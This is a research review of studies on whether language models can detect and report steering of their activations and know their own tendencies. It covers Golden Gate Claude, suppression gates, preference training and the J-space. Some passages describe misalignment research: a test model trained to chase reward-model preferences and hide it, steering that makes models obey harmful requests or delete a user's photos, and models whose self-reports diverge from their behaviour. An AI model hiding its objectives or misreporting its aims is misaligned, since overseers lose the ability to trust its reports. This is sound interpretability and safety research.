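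Lederman and Mahowald made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the paper. They took the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote a long prompt about Qwen itself, detection at the early layers fell with that prompt too. A short prompt about another model raised the yes-rate, though often not as high as the rate for Qwen itself. They no longer rely on the gap as evidence.

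A model that notices something odd does not necessarily know that the oddity is in its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, the researchers told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, without steering them. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both done well at telling steered trials from ordinary ones, but they often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a separate option for tampering with the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A model that reports steering may therefore have noticed only that something is unusual.

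### Evidence that some content gets through

Other studies suggest that "content-agnostic" is too strong for at least some models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking their Qwen model to choose the concept from a shuffled, numbered list. The answer was a digit, so the vector could not produce the right answer just by making the concept's name more likely. Under the most favourable of 24 prompts, activations near the end of the network indicated the right number 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

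Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. A leftover trace of "death" could make the line "death" stand out in the list, as a recently read word catches a reader's eye. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The information about which concept was present was also greatest under a prompt where the model did no better than chance at yes-or-no detection, so its activations could carry information about an injected concept that was missing from its answers.

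Experiments on the network's internals also show that detecting a steering vector and naming its subject are separate processes. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection was best when the vector was added at the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late ones. To measure naming on its own, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the subject. When they reset a group of features involved in the yes-or-no detection decision to their unsteered values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

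However, how often this model noticed a vector depended heavily on the concept, from 97% of trials for "trees" to none for "monuments". A detector can be more sensitive to some concepts than to others without reporting which one it detected.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a model that also processes images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a blank grey image and added a concept vector while it answered. They asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought and what the thought was. It named the exact concept, as a thought, in 31.3% of 150 trials. When they added the same vectors but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept in 3.3% of trials. It made three false claims in 972 trials without steering.

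If continued steering alone were supplying the word, Gemma should have given it in answer to both questions. The question about thoughts evidently drew out something that the plain question did not. This doesn't show that Gemma recognised the concept internally before naming it, because "the first word that comes to mind" may have strong stock answers that a moderate vector cannot displace. It does show that not every model falls back on "apple".

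Tests of five other image models gave little evidence that the ability is general. Qwen3-VL-8B said it detected a thought in 61.3% of trials but named it exactly in only 3.3%, compared with 8.7% under steering alone. Gemma was often wrong about where the concept had come from. It said it saw the concept in the blank image in 22.7% of trials, and in 51% at twice the steering strength. When the image showed some other object, Gemma detected the injection in 15.3% of trials, down from 44.7%.

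### Judging how strong the vector is

A model could know how strong an injection is without knowing which concept was injected. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (December 2025) tried Lindsey's prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the Llama that Lederman and Mahowald used. The model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. Its performance collapsed on tasks involving several concepts, such as picking the injected one from a list. But it classified the vector's strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

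The 20% does not show that the small model matches Opus, because a general shift towards "yes" explains its yes-or-no detection. Its judgement of strength is harder to dismiss, although a stronger vector also distorts the answer more, and that distortion might happen to favour the right label. Another test on the same model avoids this problem by altering two sentences at different strengths and asking which was altered more strongly. The model chose correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but only when the vectors were added at early layers.

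A detector that can't identify what a vector represents could still measure steering strength, because strength depends on how far the activations have moved, whatever the direction. A model could therefore report strength accurately without knowing whether the vector stood for bread or betrayal.

### Why naming the bridge proves little

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models often said that something was there but could not name it. Golden Gate Claude, by contrast, named the bridge in nearly every reply, but in the saved chats it never said that anything had altered its processing. Anthropic's clamp stayed on while the model answered, so it was always likely to name the bridge. The conversation was also full of references to the bridge, and the user's questions often named it.

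A correct name under those conditions therefore shows only that the steering worked, since a model that could detect nothing would also give it. To treat the name as evidence of introspective access, the researcher would have to remove the vector before asking, keep the steered text out of the conversation, and offer the concept among alternatives. That would test whether the model could identify the cause of its earlier fixation when the fixation was no longer producing the answer.

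### How well Nisbett and Wilson fit

Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. They describe a genuine sense that processing is unusual, which carries no information about the content, followed by a confabulated account of that content. The comparison works reasonably well for the confabulation. Shoppers who did not know why they had chosen the right-hand stockings gave common ideas about why people choose stockings, and Qwen gave a common word.

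The first part does not fit, because the shoppers noticed nothing unusual. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know much of the content of their own minds, such as what they are attending to or feeling, but doubted that people can observe the processes behind it. A model that correctly says "yes" and then wrongly says "apple" has the opposite problem, since it has registered a change in its processing but not the content. The models were also not explaining their behaviour, as the shoppers were. Claude's invented short story about "bread" is closer to what the shoppers did, because Claude offered it as a reason for something it appeared to have done.

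Nisbett and Wilson reported that outside observers, told only about the situation, gave much the same reasons as the participants. If "apple" is a similar guess, an unsteered Qwen should make it too. Lederman and Mahowald found that "apple" was very unlikely under the injection prompt without steering, with a probability of at most 0.014% at any layer, but an unsteered model that is about to answer "no" wouldn't be expected to name a thought. A fairer test would begin the unsteered model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and measure how often it continues with "apple". If it did so much less often than the steered model, then the disturbance itself would be producing the word, and "apple" would be an effect of steering as well as a guess about it.

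## Why do models deny steering that their activations register?

Qwen correctly answered "yes" but misnamed the concept as "apple". Steered models more often answer "no", though the vector sometimes affects how they word the denial. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards irony and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It said no, and added that the question made it feel "a bit like a character in a philosophical joke". When steered towards mirrors, it again said no and discussed the limits of self-perception. Gemma never reported either concept in 100 trials, though both seem to have influenced its wording.

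The vector clearly had some effect inside the model, but something kept that effect from changing the answer. Researchers can use open models to look for what blocked it.

### Reading a "yes" before the last layers

A language model normally converts its activations into word scores after its last layer. The logit lens does this at an earlier layer, which shows the next word the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose that a few layers from the end, the lens gives "yes" a score of 3 and "no" a score of 1. If those are the only options, "yes" has an 88% chance. If the remaining layers then lower the score for "yes" by 1 and raise the score for "no" by 4, the chance of "yes" drops to 5%, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell that "yes" was ahead earlier.

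Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues found this pattern in a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening exchange they had written. Then they removed the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, began its reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. Because the model had written nothing odd that it could reread and the vector was no longer active, any effect on that probability had to come from activations stored earlier.

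The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without steering and 0.3% with it, so anyone sampling replies would have concluded that the model had not detected the steering. Under the lens, a gap between steered and unsteered runs opened at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could approach 100% on steered runs. The last two or three layers removed most of the gap.

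The result shows that information about the steering came close to producing a "yes", but it doesn't show that the model had reached a conclusion that its last layers then hid. Late layers revise earlier guesses on all sorts of questions, and the lens might also show a popular wrong answer to a quiz question before later layers replace it with the right one.

### What the model read beforehand

The jump to 39.9% mentioned earlier came when the prompt included a document on how a transformer can draw on its own earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study. The document raised the log odds of a "yes" by about 5.4 with steering and about 1.4 without it (from 0.2% to 0.8%), so it did more than make the model more likely to say yes in general. Meaningless filler of the same length, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of human introspection all helped much less.

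The model did not need the document when the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at that moment. Averaged over steered and unsteered runs, it was right 68% of the time with no document and 84% with the meaningless filler, where guessing would give 50%. But the model could answer this question without noticing any interference, much as someone who has just heard about cats can say that cats come to mind. The document also lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

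Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. Training on human feedback may have penalised models for claiming unusual abilities, training text may rarely show an AI introspecting, or models may answer a strange question with a cautious "no".

### What holds the "no" in place

The Gemma study comes closest to a mechanism. The researchers used transcoders, which do for a layer's feed-forward component roughly what a sparse autoencoder does for activations. They scored each feature by how far it pushed the answer towards "yes":

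push = a · [d · (u_yes − u_no)]

Here a is the feature's activity, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions that the final conversion uses to score the two words. The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". The strongest gate, at layer 45 of 62, is most active without steering and fades as steering gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the vector.

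The vector enters at layer 37. In the layers just after it, the vector activates features that the researchers call evidence carriers, each of which becomes more active as the activations move further in its preferred direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some relate to a subject, such as geological vocabulary when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and changes of topic. The carriers reduce the activity of the gates, and once that activity is low enough, the model can say "yes".

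In an invented example, the gate starts at 6, each unit of evidence lowers it by 1, and the log odds of "yes" are 2 minus the gate's value.

| Run | Evidence | Gate | Log odds of "yes" | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 6 | −4 | 2% |
| Steered, weak evidence | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Steered, strong evidence | 7 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Steered, carriers switched off | 0 | 6 | −4 | 2% |

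In Gemma, switching off the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate under steering. Resetting the gates to their unsteered values removed most of the detections. When the researchers instead copied the gates' steered values into unsteered runs, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Removing the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" made no meaningful difference. This model therefore says "yes" mainly because steering weakens its tendency to say "no".

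This accounts for the denial about irony. A concept can affect the model's wording by other routes while the gates stay high, and the gates stayed higher for concepts that Gemma rarely detected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues think the gates may also explain why the signal fades in Qwen, but nobody has checked. Gemma's main gate acts about three quarters of the way through the network, whereas Qwen's signal disappears at the very end, so the mechanism may differ between the two models.

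*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar arrangement in three smaller models, which had to say which of ten positions had received a vector, or answer "none". Groups of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped to choose which. When the researchers gave the middle-layer heads the outputs they would have had without steering, the models answered "none" far more often than under ordinary steering, even though the later heads still had information about the true position. In Gemma 3 27B, removing whole attention layers did little, so the gating probably involves different components in different models and tasks.

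### How preference training changes the answer

Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of unsteered trials and about as often in steered ones. To see when this changed, the researchers tested published snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies, left the false claims in place. They fell to about zero after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for each pair is

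loss = −log σ(β(g₁ − g₂))

Here σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability, g₁ is how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred reply, g₂ is the same for the rejected reply, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as g₁ − g₂ grows.

The researchers then retrained the supervised snapshot in several ways. The table gives the detection rate on steered trials minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

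| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, without safety examples | +11.5 |
| Preference pairs, safety examples only | +3.8 |
| Pairs with preferred and rejected shuffled | +0.6 |
| Pairs with preferred and rejected swapped | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse replies seems to matter more than their subject, though the researchers could not explain why. The result complicates the idea that post-training suppresses an ability the model already had, because a "yes" from the earlier snapshots carried no information about steering. Post-training made "no" the model's default answer, and a "yes" is informative only when the model usually says "no".

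Detection also depended on the role Gemma was playing. It was strongest in the ordinary chat format. When the researchers swapped the speakers or removed their labels, detection was weaker but still free of false positives. It was unreliable when Gemma wrote the lines of an AI character called Bob or a scene in a story, and in those cases Gemma reported steering that had not happened.

### Removing the refusal direction

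Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction r, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Researchers can remove it by subtracting from each activation h the part that lies along r:

h′ = h − w · (h·r / ‖r‖²) · r

The weight w sets how much to remove. With this direction removed, Gemma detected steering in 63.8% of trials, up from 10.8%, and both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1%, up from 4.6%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. These figures are for a steering strength of 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection also improved in four other models, though only slightly in OLMo, and removing a random direction of the same size did not help.

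The rise from 10.8% to 63.8% is a shift of about 2.7 in log odds. If the true false positive rate had been about 0.5%, which could easily produce no false positives in a modest number of trials, the same shift would have raised it to about 7%. So the removal may have made Gemma more willing to say "yes" in every trial, without making it any better at telling steered trials from unsteered ones. Even then, reluctance would have been keeping Gemma from reporting steering it had detected. The gates kept working after the removal, which suggests that refusal causes denials separately from the gates.

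To test whether the reluctance was specific to inner states, the researchers trained five models on about 1,000 preference pairs. The preferred replies said the model had some counterpart of human inner states, and the rejected ones gave the usual denial ("As an LLM, unlike humans, I can't..."). This training improved detection of steering in all five models at strength 2 and kept false positives near zero. Training on an emotional style of writing instead led to many false claims, and training the models to hedge had no effect.

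The largest gain in detection came from a single trained vector that the researchers added to one layer's feed-forward output in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make Gemma report an injected thought when there was one and deny it otherwise. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and false positives stayed at zero. The vector helped even when the researchers injected the concept at a later layer, which suggests that it mainly changed how readily Gemma reported what it had registered. The trained vector is itself a steering vector, and it was also present on control trials, where Gemma answered "No, I do not detect an injected thought."

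### When removing the denial does not help

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a case in which reluctance seems especially likely. Other researchers had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness or fear. Ferrara added it to Llama and Qwen models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether the change was pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The pain vector affected the models' behaviour. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness vector.

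The models almost never named pain, and Qwen2.5-32B never did in 2,880 steered trials. Yet a probe on the activations just before the answer distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy across the models. Ferrara also tested versions of Qwen with an add-on that others had trained to stop the model denying feelings. Under one wording, the 7-billion-parameter version gave a different stock answer, "a pattern with no emotional character", in 90% to 96% of trials, including those with no steering.

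Ferrara used 80 tasks to train a different add-on to report the injected state, and it answered all 40 new tasks correctly. The visible text was the same in every condition, so the answer had to come from the activations. These models apparently lacked a link between the state and the words for it, and permission to talk about feelings did not create one. Gemma may already have had such a link, at least for some concepts. The comparison with Gemma is loose, because the models, concepts and methods of removing denial differed.

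The probe's accuracy also makes the denials seem more puzzling than they are, because a probe can read information that the model itself never uses, as Rubin and colleagues showed with untrained networks. An earlier study by the same author, Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found a signal that did reach the output. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer every time it was asked whether anything had changed, but its confidence in that answer separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is guessing. None of the eight open models in that study could tell altered and unaltered runs apart in words.

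### Training models to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. They added each vector at a single token, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the seven models gave a false positive. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named the concept after |
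|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The trained models mainly detect steering along directions similar to those used in training. When Rivera and Africa built concept vectors by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected at least about two thirds of those whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was above 0.6, and at most 9% of those that were much less similar. It detected none of the random directions. A sparse autoencoder feature, like the one Anthropic clamped, may or may not be similar enough to the training vectors for the model to detect it.

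They also traced how the trained Gemma turns a vector into a report. The disturbances that different concepts cause point in different directions at layer 28, where the vector enters, and gradually turn towards one shared direction by the last layer. The untrained model transforms them in a similarly predictable way, but the result does not trigger a report. Training therefore seems to have adapted an existing process and connected it to the model's answer.

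The trained models resisted harmful steering no better than they had resisted steering on the trivia questions. When Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards obeying harmful requests, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength, though about 22 points of that gap existed without steering.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* taught a Llama model with only one billion parameters to identify which of ten sentences had been injected with a vector. Averaged over layers and strengths, its accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Training on random vectors raised it only to 14.9%. The researchers also report that the skill carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, and the best settings reached 100%. But guessing would give 50%, so the average is weak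 evidence of a general skill.

### Could trained denial explain "I'm not actually obsessed"?

Golden Gate Claude's denial in riceissa's chat continued, "As an artificial intelligence, I don't have any particular obsession". This resembles the stock denial in the rejected replies that the Gemma researchers trained against. Claude 3 Sonnet had also gone through post-training, and a learned habit of disclaiming inner states could have produced the sentence regardless of the clamp.

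Other replies in the chat fit this explanation badly. If the model had a firm habit of denying inner states, it should not have said that it was fascinated by the bridge and never got tired of it. Its next denial was about the visible text, which training on whether an AI has feelings would not cover. The word "obsessed" may also have sounded like an accusation, which an assistant might politely reject with or without a clamp.

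Training could have hidden Golden Gate Claude's detection of the steering only if the model did detect it, and nobody published its activations during that conversation. The gate circuit does not settle the matter, because the researchers found it in another company's model by asking about injected thoughts, and they did not test whether the same features respond to a question about obsession. The comparison with refusal-free Claude models in Lindsey's study, mentioned earlier, does not support the idea that training hid a detection either.

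Researchers could test whether trained denial is the cause by asking riceissa's question of an open model with a similar fixation, with the refusal direction in place and again with it removed. If it is the cause, the answers given without the refusal direction should mention interference more often when the steering vector is on than when it is off. Ferrara's results suggest that the model might instead replace its denials with another stock answer, whether or not it is being steered.

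## What do these reports show about a model's access to its own objectives?

Users asked Golden Gate Claude why it kept mentioning a bridge, but developers and auditors would also like to ask a model what it is trying to achieve and rely on the answer. Steering experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether they can, because changing what a model writes may not change what it is trying to do.

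### A concept, a propensity and an objective

A concept is active when the model's activations contain the direction that represents it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is active when Claude reads a guidebook to San Francisco, but we can't infer from that alone what Claude will do next. A propensity is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as choosing the riskier of two bets. An objective is an outcome that a model pursues by different means in different situations, changing its approach when something blocks the usual one.

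*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test model with a known objective, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, all reward models (the models that score an assistant's answers during training) share 52 odd preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate and one against telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The preferences have nothing in common except the score they are supposed to earn. A model with 47 separate habits could behave the same way on those 47 as a model that aims for the score, so the other five are the better test, because a model that aims for the score should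 act on them too.

By this standard, a steered fixation is an active concept, held far above its normal range, which produces something like a propensity for as long as the clamp is on. The clamp makes words about the bridge more likely at each step, which can look a little like an objective because a question about money and a request for a love story both end at the bridge. A model that aimed to discuss the bridge could also lead up to it without mentioning it, for example by asking where the user was going on holiday, or refuse a game that banned the subject. Golden Gate Claude accepted riceissa's game, tried to keep the rule and lost, as we would expect of an assistant with its usual aims and something interfering with them. The clamp would produce fog anyway, because fog is close in meaning to the bridge, so the model's hints about fog and marine winds need not show that it was looking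 for another route once the names were forbidden.

Other interventions come closer to changing an objective. When Ou overwrote a request for a haiku about a cellphone with one about a quark, the models adopted the new request as their task and quoted it as if the user had written it. The vectors that pushed reasoning models into tool calls changed a kind of decision, which is closer to a propensity.

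### Two conclusions that the bridge chats do not support

Golden Gate Claude told riceissa that it had "decided to be whimsical", when a clamp had caused the behaviour. This mistake tells us little about whether the model has access to its own aims, because the clamp was not one of them. An accurate answer would have reported interference, but Claude 3 Sonnet was never trained with a clamped feature and had no occasion to learn words for one. Training presumably did reward it for refusing to help steal cars and for explaining the refusal, so it may have learned to connect the aim behind a refusal with its explanation.

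A self-description that matches the model's behaviour doesn't show that Anthropic installed a goal or that the model could see one. At the end of the game, Golden Gate Claude wrote that it would "never get tired of admiring her beauty", and it did keep writing about the bridge. But the same clamp made bridge words more likely in both that declaration of love and the recipes, so the description and the behaviour would match whether or not any goal existed.

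| What the model wrote | Tempting conclusion | Why it does not follow | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had "decided to be whimsical" | It has no access to its aims | The clamp was not an aim, and the model never met one in training | Change an aim that training gave it and see whether its account changes |
| It would "never get tired" of the bridge | It has a bridge goal and can see it | The clamp pushes the words and the behaviour alike | Clamp the feature while the model acts, then release it and ask |

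The test in the last row is hard to run on a fixation because the text the model wrote under the clamp reveals the answer. Fine-tuning avoids this because the change stays in the weights, so researchers can open a new conversation, with none of the model's earlier choices in it, and ask the model what it tends to do.

### Tendencies that models learn and can then describe

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". The training examples showed a model choosing the risky option in many made-up scenarios but did not label that option as risky, so the models could not have copied the description from them.

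Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. In a choice between flats, for example, one weight might apply to price and another to distance from work. When asked for these weights as numbers, the models could report them accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

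However, training a model to report on itself can also change the behaviour it reports on. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tuned models to predict a measure of their own acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. Every tuned model predicted its own measure far better than its untuned version did. But the tuning also changed how acquiescent the models were, so comparing the predictions with their behaviour before tuning overstated their self-knowledge. A fair comparison uses behaviour measured again after tuning.

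Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what the risk training changes inside a model. They used Gemma 3 12B and a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while keeping the original weights fixed. An adapter on a single layer worked as well as adapters on every layer. They recorded what the single-layer adapter added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage on the battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along nearly the same line in both texts, so the fine-tuning had in effect built a steering vector.

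*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the simplest kind of adapter, with rank 1, is enough to produce the self-descriptions. The change that such an adapter makes to a layer's output can be written as

change = (a · x) b

where x is the layer's input and a and b are vectors that training sets. Steering adds αv. The adapter therefore also adds a fixed direction, b, and differs only in that its strength, a · x, depends on the text. The paper also found that a single steering vector could recover the full effect, and that the representations involved were specific to each domain. A general ability to inspect one's own tendencies would more naturally use something common to all of them.

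Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector directly on the risky or safe choices, without an adapter, and added it only at the last token before the model's answer. The steered model identified itself as risky or safe at least as reliably as the fine-tuned one. When they translated the direction from a safety-trained adapter into vocabulary, the top ten words included "lowering", "cautious", "cautions" and "clarinet". The researchers suggest that the model already has a representation of caution that many of its circuits use, and that training only has to find it.

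Lindsey takes the result as a sign that models know their propensities partly through an introspective mechanism. Golden Gate Claude suggests a simpler reading. The steering vector is active while the model describes itself, so it directly makes the answer "risky" more likely. The same applies to the fine-tuned models if their training amounts to adding a constant vector that stays on during the question. Asking the steered model whether some other person or AI system takes risks would help separate the two readings. If it called everyone risky, its self-description would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. A similar control by Lederman and Mahowald removed much of the apparent detection of injected thoughts.

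One failure that Wang and colleagues report also fits the simpler reading. They trained models to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to play safe otherwise. The models learned the rule almost perfectly and applied it to new examples, but when asked whether they had such a trigger, they did worse than the original model. A vector towards "risky" supplies a word for a general tendency but no words for the condition "only when the trigger appears". However, Betley and colleagues had better results on this task, and Wang and colleagues' adapter failed as well as their vector, so the failure does not show a limit specific to steering.

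### Separate directions for what a model says and what it does

If a model's description of a propensity came from the propensity itself, changing the propensity should change the description. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two psychology games in which a player earns more by turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further, at the risk of losing. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. They applied each steering vector at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires, which took place in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

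The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which they grouped into four families by the source of the contrast between more and less risk. To measure a vector's effect, they added it in one run, subtracted it in another, and divided the difference between the results by the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. They counted an effect only if this ratio exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-description |
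|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk questionnaire, 6.9 on the personality one |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not change behaviour in any of the 40 combinations with a game. Vectors built from the models' own choices did the reverse, changing behaviour in all 16 combinations. Raising the strength did not make either kind of vector reliably change both what the models said about themselves and how they behaved.

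Only the instructions moved both, and this depended largely on their wording. "Flip as many cards as possible" is a request for risk, but also for a large number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such surface cues from the vectors, the vectors from the instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and those from the models' own choices kept 74%.

The vectors that move behaviour are nearly at right angles to those that move self-description, so the researchers could combine them. They took a direction B from the first kind and a direction S from the second, each of length 1, and used

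v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

where β sets the share of S, s is +1 or −1, and normalising rescales the result to length 1. In a toy space with B = (1, 0), S = (0, 1) and β = 0.5, s = +1 gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises both risk-taking and the description of it. With s = −1 the result is (0.71, −0.71). The model then takes more risks and describes itself as more cautious.

In the real models, the first kind of mixture moved words and behaviour the same way in 91% of cases. The second kind moved them in opposite ways in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). The agreement in the first kind came from the researchers' choice of sign, but someone who saw only those mixtures would find a bold model that calls itself bold, and might well credit it with self-knowledge. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies against inferring that a model can see its goal because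 its explanation matches its behaviour.

Behaviour and self-description did not separate completely. Some of the vectors that changed behaviour also changed self-description a little, and in those cases it was harder to make the two conflict. This was most difficult in Ministral and not difficult at all in Qwen.

Wang and colleagues trained a vector on choices and got a matching self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues also derived vectors from choices but got almost none. The range of choices may explain the difference. The risk training covered many kinds of scenario, so the easiest direction to learn may have been a general one for risk, which the model also uses when it talks. The vectors derived from one game kept only 7% of their effect on behaviour in the other game. They seem to represent something like "more cards" rather than a propensity for risk, so they give the model little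 to say about its character. The models and the questions differed too. Testing the trained vector on the games and questionnaires would show how much each difference matters.

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model, but they did not test this. Their study measured one propensity in mid-sized models through single decisions. It did not test objectives, which would need tasks long enough for a model to change how it pursues them.

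### Which internal representations a model can report

The separation between saying and doing would make sense if only part of a model's processing were open to report. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, called the Jacobian lens, improves on the logit lens by allowing for directions that change their meaning from layer to layer. It does this with a matrix

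J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J measures how much a small change to the residual stream h at one layer would change the final vector, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. Multiplying J by an activation and converting the result into word scores gives a list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts, which may differ from what it is about to say in this one.

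Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers call the part of the activation made up of these active directions the J-space. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

To test whether this small part controls what a model reports, they split ordinary concept vectors into a part in the J-space, which carried a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped one concept for another, keeping all the swaps the same size.

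| What the researchers swapped | How often the new concept reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero. Lindsey's injected-thoughts test gave a similar result. The small part produced reports of the injected concept nearly as often as the word directions did, and the large part produced few such reports, even at several times the strength.

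The part of the activation outside the J-space still affects what the model does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. Changing the line length in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the length the model reported, but not where it broke the lines.

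In these cases, the model acted on one value and reported another. The paper allows that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space, in which case the model could carry it out and have nothing to report. But the model could also bring information into the J-space when a question required it. The line length was absent while the model was continuing the text, and appeared when the researchers asked for it. A model may therefore be able to answer a question even if the relevant information was missing from its J-space beforehand.

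Conversely, something can enter the J-space without appearing in the reply. The researchers first found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred in choices with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Then they wrote the other option into its reply. In 88% of cases, the model then argued for that option. Right after the planted choice, the word "BUT" was strongly present in its J-space, far more than when they planted its preferred option or a factual error. The argument misrepresents the model's preference, but the activations carry a trace of the conflict between that preference and the planted choice. This is another reason not to infer from a false explanation that a model lacks access to its objectives, although reading "BUT" as an objection is an interpretation.

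In one of the paper's examples, which used no steering, the researchers told the model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" appeared in its J-space, followed by "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of such trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may have registered that it had failed to follow the instruction, but the researchers call this speculative, since the instruction itself might bring up those words.

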